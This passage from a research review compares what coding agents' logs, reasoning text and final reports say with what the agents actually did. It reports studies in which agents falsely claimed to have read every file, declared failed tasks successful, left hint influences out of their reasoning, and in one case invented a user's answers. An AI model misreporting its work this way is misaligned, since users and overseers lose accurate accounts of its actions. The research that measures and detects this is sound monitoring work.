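One could object that this makes the agent's log unnecessary. Vispute and Kadam call their intercepted data "ground truth", and if the kernel handles every file and connection, its record might seem to be the work itself.

But a kernel recorder's designers also choose what to keep. AgentSpy leaves out frequent system calls that don't name a file, a host or a program, which keeps the record to a manageable size. It also starts recording only after the machine is ready, so it would not log a package that somebody installed during preparation. The ledger that Dai and colleagues used keeps only an exit code from the last command, whose output never goes back to the model. These decisions are sensible, but the designers made them before the session, as a scaffold's designers do.

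An independent recorder is valuable because its mistakes have different causes. Suppose a scaffold misses 5% of a certain kind of event and a second recorder misses 10%. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.5% of these events will be missing from both records (0.05 × 0.10). If the same fault causes the misses, up to 5% could be missing from both, and comparing the records would not reveal them.

Khatchadourian encountered this limit in the deletion experiment described earlier. He found every deletion by comparing the records with a separate list made as each tool finished. A check for required tool names found only half of the affected runs, because the calls deleted from the other half were optional. But the same running program produced both the list and the records, and he notes that both could omit the same call.

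Dai and colleagues also checked their second recorder, the ledger, against a third. They retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This makes errors in the ledger's record of calls unlikely, but it doesn't test the record of processes and files, because the provider never received those.

A recorder on the agent's machine, like a copy of its disk, does not record what happens on other people's systems. If an agent pays an invoice, only the bank or the supplier can confirm that the money arrived.

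## Experiments on what agents write about their own work

Much of a log is text that the agent wrote, including its reasoning, stated plan and final report. Independent recorders can show which commands the agent ran and which files changed, but they can't check the reasons it gives. Researchers have tested the accuracy of agent-written text in two groups of controlled experiments. Some check whether the reasoning text includes something that influenced the answer, and others compare the agent's claims about its work with a record of its actions or with the results.

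### Planting a hint

Researchers usually call reasoning text a "chain of thought", and they call it faithful if it correctly describes the process that led to the answer. They normally can't see that process, so the standard test introduces one known influence on the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used a typical four-step version of this test.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and save its answer.
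2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this design in 2023. In some of their prompts, the right answer to every example question was in the same position, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

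Those models had not been specially trained to reason before answering. In 2025 Anthropic tested two that had. When they followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young adds that when further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Comparing answers can show that a hint mattered, but not how the model used it. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced the computation inside a model that had been given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary derivation, but internally it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4. Tracing the computation provides better evidence than a changed answer, but it takes a lot of work for each example and requires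 access to the model's weights.

### Hint tests in 2026

Young ran the four-step test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The answer changed to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently score higher. The acknowledgement rate was 79% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% for hints presented as the model's own earlier answer.

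The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its result in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the AI judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment. A second method of marking the same texts gave DeepSeek-R1 94.8%. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, because Young asked each question only once without it and a model's answer can vary between runs. Such cases would make reasoning text look less faithful than it is.

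A rough keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of final answers. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Some providers withhold reasoning text, and a log without it would omit most of these acknowledgments.

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location makes a difference. They asked 15 open-weight models for views on matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also included identically worded evidence of the user's own views in either the user's message or a tool result.

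Their criterion was stricter than Young's. To count as faithful, a model had to write that it was going to adapt its answer; mentioning the user's politics in passing was not enough. All 15 models met this criterion less often when the evidence came from a tool result, by between 8 and 77 percentage points.

A low rate matters little if a model seldom adapts its answers, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model adapts its answer without writing that it is doing so:

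$$\text{unstated adaptation} = \text{share of answers adapted} \times (1 - \text{share of those stated})$$

If a model adapts half its answers and discloses this in 40% of those cases, then 30% of all its answers are adapted without disclosure (0.5 × 0.6). On this measure too, every model did worse with tool results, by 3 to 21 points. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source reduced the difference for seven models but increased it for four.

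Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call and its result in advance, so the models did not choose to look anything up. Answering opinion questions is also very different from fixing code. Still, the finding is discouraging for anyone who reads agent logs, because a full log would contain the email from which a model inferred the user's views but might not show that this email, out of everything the agent retrieved, had affected the answer.

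### When the model needs to write its reasoning

A model can follow a hint, such as a professor's choice of option C, without writing anything first, so whatever it writes may be a justification for an answer it already has. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the failures in hint tests, and that reasoning text becomes informative when the model can't do the task without it. Similarly, someone multiplying two large numbers on paper has to write down real intermediate results because the later steps use them.

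Others have made related objections. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats reasoning text as a scratchpad rather than the model's account of itself. METR's experiments suggest that this text might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete text as unfaithful, even though any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. When they let models write more, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

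In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested the scratchpad idea directly. They took a correct answer with at least three written steps, made one step wrong, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. If the model then gave a wrong answer, it had probably relied on the altered step.

With the small model Gemma-2-9B, this happened in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. Its ordinary accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it relied on its text more when the task was harder for it. The kinds of alteration also differed between the sets, which could also have explained the result, so Jia and Mu changed numbers in both easy and hard arithmetic. The altered numbers led to wrong answers far more often in the hard problems (64.5%).

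This is good support for Emmons and colleagues, with two reservations. A model trained to reason at length resisted the altered steps better, so a correct final answer may mean that the model detected and corrected them. Jia and Mu also acknowledge that they tested whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation that produced the answer.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found omissions even in reasoning text that the model needed to answer correctly. In one task, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning text, so the text could not be a justification for an answer the model already had. They then removed one item from the record, such as the patient's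 sex, and generated many new responses.

Let $p_1$ be the share of correct diagnoses with the item in the record, and $p_0$ the share without it. The smallest share of correct diagnoses that the item must have influenced is

$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

If the model is right 50% of the time with the item and 40% without it, *R* is 20%. The formula assumes that including the item doesn't make the model more likely to reach the diagnosis without relying on it.

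On average, *R* was at least 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry about the drug thyroxine, yet the model almost never used either in its written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues also tested adding the item only after the model had settled on a diagnosis. For the patient's sex, this produced only about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence must have come earlier, while the model was writing its reasoning.

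They explain the mixed evidence by suggesting that a model may need to write to reach an answer without needing to write about every factor that affects it. They expect reasoning text to become reliable about a factor when the model must devote many consecutive steps to it, but have not tested this. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, and the tasks were harmless.

In a coding session, then, reasoning text is likely to be better evidence of intermediate results than of everything that influenced a decision. Suppose the agent in the date example wrote, "The test expects the day first, so I will swap day and month." The first half probably contributed to the fix, because the agent needed to know the expected order to choose the right change. But if a comment in the code had also recommended the swap and the reasoning text didn't mention it, that omission would be weak evidence that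 the agent had ignored the comment.

### What the reasoning experiments can show about routine work

The three designs answer different questions, and none of them gives an error rate for ordinary sessions.

| Design | What it can show | What remains unknown about routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint | Reasoning text can omit something that changed the answer | How often this happens when nobody has planted anything |
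| Alter a written step | The model relies on its earlier text | Whether that text describes the model's internal computation |
| Remove an item from the input | Many responses leave out a factor that mattered | Whether the factor influenced one particular response |

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes the first limitation, that hint tests plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance. It also cites unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. For example, a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give an argument for each answer. Unfaithful reasoning therefore isn't confined to tests with planted hints, but neither those tests nor the paired questions show how often it occurs in coding sessions.

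The last row of the table matters most to investigators, who usually have one log of one session. An investigator could delete a suspicious sentence from the context and run the model again, as in the earlier example of the "TNS" error message. That would show how much the sentence tends to affect what the model does, but it couldn't prove that the sentence had an effect in the original session.

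### Claims to have read every file

An agent's claims about what it did are easier to test than its claims about why, because its actions leave tool calls and results in the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents reported reading with what they had opened.

Each of the five review tasks ended in a one-page brief. Three involved code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of infrastructure settings (100 files), and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files). The other two were checking 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next few weeks of work from 519 documents. The agent was asked to report how it had scoped its review, and nothing in the prompts pressured it to exaggerate.

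Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. Every commercial model's context window was large enough to hold all the files.

Smyth and colleagues identified false claims in three steps.

1. Before the runs, software listed the lines in each file that occurred in no other file.
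2. After a run, it searched the tool results for those lines. A file counted as touched if at least one of its unique lines had reached the agent or a sub-agent. A file name alone was not enough.
3. If the agent had missed any files, an AI judge received the final report and the list of missed files. It decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it undisclosed, or explicitly claimed a complete review.

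The first two steps need no interpretation. For the third, the researchers made the judgement eight times for each incomplete run, and all eight judgements were the same for 91% of those runs.

Agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either falsely claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not disclose the omission (27.5%). The table gives rounded figures for some of the models.

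| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Did not disclose it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

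Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Others were more subtle. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but compiling a file does not put its contents in the model's context, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in another run that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and it named the largest group it had not read.

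Smyth and colleagues had hidden defects in the files, and agents that skipped files missed more of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers at least knew that the review was partial.

In a second experiment, with 1,200 runs, the researchers required half the agents to delegate work to sub-agents and prohibited the others from doing so. Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 87% to 97%. Among incomplete reviews, the share with a misleading report rather than an honest admission rose from 81% to 94%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%.

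These rates should not be applied to all agent work. They come from only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

The file test is lenient, however, because reading one line is enough to count a file as touched. Of the runs that touched every file, 18% read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs after reading 57% of their lines, and its run still counted as complete. The test also relies on complete logs. If a tool had lost the records of some file reads or of a sub-agent's session, a truthful report would have looked false. The researchers had to collect the sub-agents' records separately.

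A claim to have checked something is harder to test than a claim to have read it. Tool results can prove that a proof entered the model's context, but there is no separate tool call for checking an argument. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in a corrected form and approved the proof. In those runs, the model claimed a line-by-line check in which every step was justified, although the faulty step had no justification.

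### Claims to have finished the task

An agent can report its actions correctly and still be wrong about the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's state shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change.

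Most of the data came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. After each run, software compares the final state of the system with the state the task required. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, and 1,730 of those runs had failed. A program searched the agents' closing messages for phrases that claimed success or admitted failure. It classified 616 failures (36%) as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as unclear. Human labels agreed with the program on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

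The 36% is a share of failures, whereas someone reading a closing message wants to know how often a claim of success is false. Assuming that every successful agent also claimed success, this is

$$\frac{616}{8{,}146 + 616} \approx 7\%$$

If all the unclear messages were also false claims of success, the figure would be about 11%. Both figures are much lower than 36% because most runs succeeded.

The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Advani found that the reasoning text from Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had. Agents reported success in 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the shop, but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani is cautious about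 the reason for the lower rate, since there was only one such setting and it may have differed in other ways.

In a second benchmark, AppWorld, the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database, so there is no closing message to interpret. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent marked 1,425 (76%) as successes. These runs cover only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always wrote "success" when they finished, which made their entries uninformative. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o.

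Newer models still make false claims, though less often in some settings. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled robots and had to judge from camera images and sensor data whether they had completed a task. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 34%. Some attempts ended at a budget limit before the agent could make any claim, and counting these as honestly reported failures would make the agents look more accurate than they were.

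AI judges were poor at finding false successes in transcripts. Advani tested five judges on tau2-bench, and none scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving three of the judges the exact task requirements did not help much. They tended to treat confident wording as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple program trained on word patterns scored about 0.83, but it worked much less well when Advani trained it on the airline tasks and tested it on the shop tasks, or the reverse.

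### Disclosures inside the log

In the transcript of the Claude Sonnet 5 run, the agent claims to have read 240 proofs, but the transcript contains tool results from only one of them. The log accurately records that the agent made this claim, but the claim is false. It is work-as-disclosed stored inside work-as-logged, and is no more reliable there than it would be in an email.

"According to the log, the agent read every file" could mean that the log contains the files' contents as tool results, or that it contains a message in which the agent claimed to have read them. Anyone who quotes a log as evidence should make clear which they mean.

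Reasoning text is harder to classify because a single sentence can be both part of the work and a statement about it. If a model works out a date in writing and then uses it, the written calculation is part of the work, and the log preserves it exactly. If the model also writes that it chose the calculation because of the user's request, that is a statement about the work and could be false or incomplete.

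Tool results can contain disclosures too, as with the script that printed "40 tests passed". A sub-agent's final report usually returns to the main agent as a tool result. If the sub-agent falsely claims to have read 50 files, the main agent may repeat the claim to the user, and the main log will appear to support it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Claude Opus 5 sometimes relays such claims without verifying them. To check such a claim, a reader would need the sub-agent's tool results, which may be in a separate file.

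## Field studies comparing plans, logs and final reports

Experiments can show that an agent's account of its work may be wrong, but not how often this happens when people use agents for their own projects. Several studies from 2026 examined records of real coding sessions to find out. They all draw at least partly on one corpus, SWE-chat, so its gaps affect all of them.

### The SWE-chat corpus

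*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers use Entire, an open-source tool that records coding agents. Entire uses hooks, small programs that run automatically when the agent or Git reaches a certain step. According to its *Overview*, Entire saves the collected data as a "checkpoint" when the developer or the agent commits a change (adds it to the project's permanent history). The checkpoint goes to a separate branch of the repository, where the researchers' software can find and download it if the repository is public.

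The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in 707 repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts and two million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and most of the rest used other well-known coding agents such as Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. More than 45% of the tool calls are shell commands, whose effects are the hardest to read from a log.

The corpus more than tripled between April and September, and some results changed with it. The share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44% in the April version to 59% in the September version, so figures from the April version may not hold for later sessions.

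The corpus leaves out developers who work on private company code and anyone who would rather not publish their conversations with an agent. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The corpus is also small compared with ordinary use. For *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues sampled 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions by 3.2 million users from June 2026 alone.

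Some of the worst sessions are probably missing too. If a developer discards everything the agent produced, there is no commit and the log never reaches the repository. An AI judge gave the captured sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be about 59.

Checkpoints also contain less than a copy of the developer's machine would. According to Entire's notes on data storage, the metadata lists the paths of the files a session touched but not their contents.

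### Measuring divergence, omission and repair

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) is the most direct comparison of an agent's plan, log and final report. It uses the April version of SWE-chat, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. The plan is every step the agent wrote that it would take, in prose or in a to-do list. The log is the sequence of tool calls, and the report is the agent's last message in the session.

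Prose and tool calls cannot be compared directly, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich converted all three into sequences of six action types: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (to-do lists and sub-agents) and other. A language model extracted the planned steps and the report's claims from the agent's prose. They then calculated three measures:

$$\text{Divergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|}$$

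$$\text{Omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of actions in } L \text{ that a claim in } R \text{ refers to}}{|L|}$$

$$\text{Repair} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R, L)}{|R|}$$

*P* is the plan, *L* is the log and *R* is the report, and bars around a letter mean the number of items in it. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of steps that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with or without other steps in between.

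Take a shorter version of the date-test session, with four actions.

| Record | Content | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read convert.py, correct it, run test_dates.py | Read, write, execute |
| Log | Runs test_dates.py (fails), reads convert.py, edits convert.py, edits the changelog | Execute, read, write, write |
| Report | I read convert.py, corrected the order of day and month, and ran test_dates.py | Read, write, execute |

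The plan and the log share "read, write" in that order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The report's three claims refer to three of the four actions, so omission is 0.25. The report matches the plan on all three steps (3/3) but has only two steps in the same order as the log (2/3), so repair is 0.33.

Positive repair means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work. Every statement in this report is true, but a reader would assume that the agent ran the test after the correction, when it had run the test only before. If the report had begun with the failed test and then described the reading and the correction, repair would have been 2/3 − 3/3, or −0.33.

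### How much of the work reports mention

Across 5,115 sessions, the final report mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions (an average omission of 0.906). In the median session, it mentioned about 5%.

These figures depend heavily on the length of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so four claims can refer to at most 7% of 59 actions. For example, "I renamed the function in 40 files" would count as a reference to one action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich consider their omission figure conservative because the AI model that matched many of the claims tended to give the agent too much credit. The one-match rule has the opposite effect, so the true share could be higher or lower than 9.4%.

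The choice of report also affects the result, because the calculation compares the agent's last message with every action since the session began. If a developer made several requests, that message may describe only the last one, and earlier messages may have covered much of the rest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the number of turns did not predict omission once they accounted for the numbers of actions and claims, so this problem may be smaller than it looks.

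The study also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. A language model given only the report listed the action types that the report implied. The list's F1 score, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of real actions that the list included, averaged 0.202, with a median of 0.143.

A report's length also limits its F1 score. If the log has 59 actions and the report lists four, all correctly, F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13. A typical report therefore scores about as well as its length allows. A developer can't reconstruct the session from such a report, but may still learn everything they need from it.

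The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a report that mentions few actions is a poor warning sign that the code will need correcting.

Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average, but greater divergence from the plan did not predict later corrections either (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). This fits Suchman's view that plans are resources for action and do not control it.

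### Do reports drift toward the plan?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate repair for the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report. The median was zero, and 38.7% of reports resembled the plan more than the log. But repair increased with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). The median was negative when agents followed their plans exactly and positive when they departed furthest from them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back toward the plan as execution departs from it.

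Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the whole plan occurs in the log in the right order. Any steps that the report shares with the plan must then also be in the log, so repair cannot be positive. More generally, the number of planned steps outside the match with the log is |*P*| × divergence, and only those steps can give the plan an advantage. This sets a ceiling:

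$$\text{Repair} \le \frac{|P| \times \text{Divergence}}{|R|}$$

In the four-action session the ceiling is 3 × 0.33 / 3, or 0.33, which equals the repair score. The ceiling rises with divergence whatever the agent writes, so some positive correlation would be likely even if agents wrote their reports without regard to their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and the effect barely changed, but this control does not remove the ceiling.

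The sessions with high divergence are better evidence because the formula allows their reports to resemble either the plan or the log. In these sessions, the typical report was closer to the plan. Swapping reports between sessions at random would show how much of the correlation remained. Until someone does this, the drift is plausible but its size is uncertain.

Even if the drift is real, it does not show that agents mislead on purpose. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that a model might use its plan as an outline for the summary, or that training might favour coherent stories, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

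### A validation check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked whether the claims were supported, using simple rules to compare some with the log and a language model to judge the rest. They found 35.3% of the claims unsupported.

To check the model, they hand-coded 99 of its judgements without seeing its verdicts. The model found support for 66 claims, but the hand coding found support for only 36. The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims (55.6%). With those totals, they would have agreed on about 45.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 1 as perfect agreement:

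$$\kappa = \frac{0.556 - 0.455}{1 - 0.455} \approx 0.185$$

This level of agreement is too low to rely on. Most of the disagreements were also in the same direction. In 37 cases only the model credited the agent, and in seven only the hand coding did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore report the 35.3% but draw no conclusion from it about how often agents make unsupported claims. The hand-coded results can't replace it, because the 99 claims were chosen to cover the model's different verdicts rather than sampled at random.

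The plan extraction did better when checked. In the 50 passages checked, about 81% of the extracted steps were in the agent's text, and 41 of the passages had no missed intentions.

### What users complained about

Another way to find false reports is to look for user complaints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, and the rest were chat histories that some developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and published with their code. A language model looked for episodes in which a user corrected or objected to what the agent had done, and a second pass removed those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes.

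In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a feature worked when it did not. These episodes, about 3,640 in total, affected at most 18% of sessions, because some may have occurred in the same session. The true rate of false reports could be higher, because the study counts only those that a user noticed and objected to in the chat.

The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but users objected less often overall, so the larger share does not necessarily mean more false reports. The increase was also not statistically significant within either group of tools, those built into code editors or those run on the command line.

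### Checking a sample of reports

For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled SWE-chat sessions, took one report from each where possible, and compared its claims with the preceding transcript. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. They do not present these figures as estimates for the whole corpus, partly because their method favoured well-documented reports.

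To learn what kinds of false claims agents make, researchers took complaints from Tang and colleagues' data and kept those in which the agent admitted the error when challenged. They sorted 339 claims into eleven subtypes.

| Category | Claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | Unfinished work reported as complete (110), conditions the code does not handle (71), an intermediate result treated as proof that something works (56) |
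| Misreported observations | 45 | Check results (21), actions (13), quantities (11) |
| Faulty explanations | 42 | Unsupported causes (25), incorrect technical rules (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | Wrong object (13), wrong version or state (12), wrong source (3) |

Some claims belong to more than one subtype, so the numbers add up to more than 339.

Agents had done real work before making many of these claims. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to GitHub and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request it was supposed to update took its code from a contributor's copy, so the push didn't update it. A reader who checked the log only for a successful push would have accepted the report.

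Dealing with a disputed report took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6), not counting the time users spent reading and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. However, Yang and colleagues did not match the two groups by task, and some of the difference may reflect frustration with failing software rather than with the agent's report.

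They also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on the eleven subtypes. It detected 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model detected 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims, the F1 score was 93% for FaithDetector and 80% for the one-line request.

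The AI judges in Advani's experiments did much worse than FaithDetector, but Advani scored them against the final state of a database, while FaithDetector was scored against the judgments of people who had read the same transcripts. FaithDetector's high score shows that software can reproduce a careful reading of the log, but the score would be the same if the log were wrong.

### Four percentages with different denominators

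Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) gives a much lower figure. The research group used an AI judge to look for "overselling", in which an agent's messages make its work seem more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. Severe cases occurred in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A case counted as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences, and if the transcript alone proved it.

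| Study | Result | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 9.4% referred to in the final report | Actions in a session, on average |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.6% involved misreported work | Episodes in which a user objected |
| Yang and colleagues | 37.2% had an unfaithful claim | Sampled reports |
| Transluce | 1.8% had severe overselling | Sessions |

The last two results are compatible, because a wrong count of to-do items makes a report unfaithful by Yang and colleagues' definition but would rarely be severe. Neither figure is comparable with Smyth and colleagues' laboratory finding that 80.4% of reports were misleading, because that percentage covers only reviews in which the agent had missed at least one file.

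### Disputes that the records could not settle

Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of 395 disputed claims (14%) because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work. This happened even though they had already excluded claims whose source material was unavailable. They also knew exactly which statement to investigate, because in every case a user had challenged the claim and the agent had admitted a problem.

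These complaints are rare direct evidence of what logs lack, because they pointed to gaps that a reader of the log would normally miss. Yang and colleagues write that a dispute may stay unresolved because code, images or information about running programs is missing, and that nobody can restore the original environment from a transcript. Some of the 56 claims may have been correct, since an agent can apologise for a mistake it did not make.

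The 14% covers only disputed claims, so it is not a general rate for logs. Disputes may arise more often where the evidence is unclear. But the users who objected could often look at the screen or run the program themselves, which a later reader of the log cannot do.

Tang and colleagues encountered the same limit twice. They could not determine the cause of 26.85% of all episodes, or of 48% of those in which the agent misreported its work. Their second pass rejected 13,778 candidate episodes. In 36% of these, the language model had inferred from a missing log entry that the agent failed to do something, when the agent might have done it outside the chat log.

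The studies treat missing log entries differently. Tang and colleagues rejected accusations based on them. Yang and colleagues did not judge a claim unfaithful just because a test was absent. Transluce instructed its judge to treat an agent's claim that tests pass as unsupported if the transcript contains no test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich followed a similar rule in their hand coding, so they found no support for "Created PR #117" in a session whose log had no command for creating a pull request.

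The stricter rule is reasonable if the log records nearly every action of that kind. Otherwise the rule counts gaps in the log as faults in the report. None of these studies measured how complete the transcripts were.

### Is the log a neutral standard?

All these studies check the agent's statements against the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich justify this by saying that the scaffold records the calls and the agent does not write the log. This is true of the list of calls, but the agent writes each call's arguments, which can determine what the log contains.

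In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, with a command that kept only output lines containing the word "Checked". The stored result was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The scaffold had stored the result accurately, after the agent's command had discarded any lines that might have listed problems.

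To-do lists blur the distinction further. The April version of SWE-chat contains 24,066 calls to two to-do list tools. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took planned steps from the text of these calls and also classified the calls themselves as "orchestrate" actions. When an agent marks "run the tests" as complete, the log contains a tool call, but the only evidence that the tests ran is the agent's statement.

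The text in a log that the agent did not write is sometimes wrong. In a case from Transluce, an agent used a tool to ask the user sixteen questions about a project. The tool was broken, and each time it returned a message that the user had answered but included no answer. The agent then invented the user's choices and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user later asked why they had not been asked any questions. Counting the tool results in this log would have given sixteen answered questions.

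Missing log entries tend to have little effect on averages, but they can undermine judgements about particular claims. Suppose the SWE-chat logs lacked 9% of tool calls, as one scaffold's records did in Dai and colleagues' tests. If the reports mentioned none of the missing calls, the share of actions they referred to would fall only from 9.4% to about 8.6%. But a single missing call could make "Created PR #117" look false when it was true.

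None of the studies used an independent recorder to check the transcripts. The Git history is a partial check because it shows which changes reached the repository, but not whether a website was running or what a user saw. Baumann and colleagues warn that if a developer and an agent edit the same file at the same time, the transcript may reflect inconsistent versions of it. Yang and colleagues often relied on later checks, such as an agent looking up which branch a pull request used, but those checks were recorded in the same transcripts.

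### Work other than coding

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to repeat their study on other kinds of work and considered two datasets of agents using ordinary computer interfaces. One stored each action and its screen coordinates but none of the agent's prose, so there was no plan or report to compare. They did not process the second dataset in time. Their results therefore apply only to coding agents.

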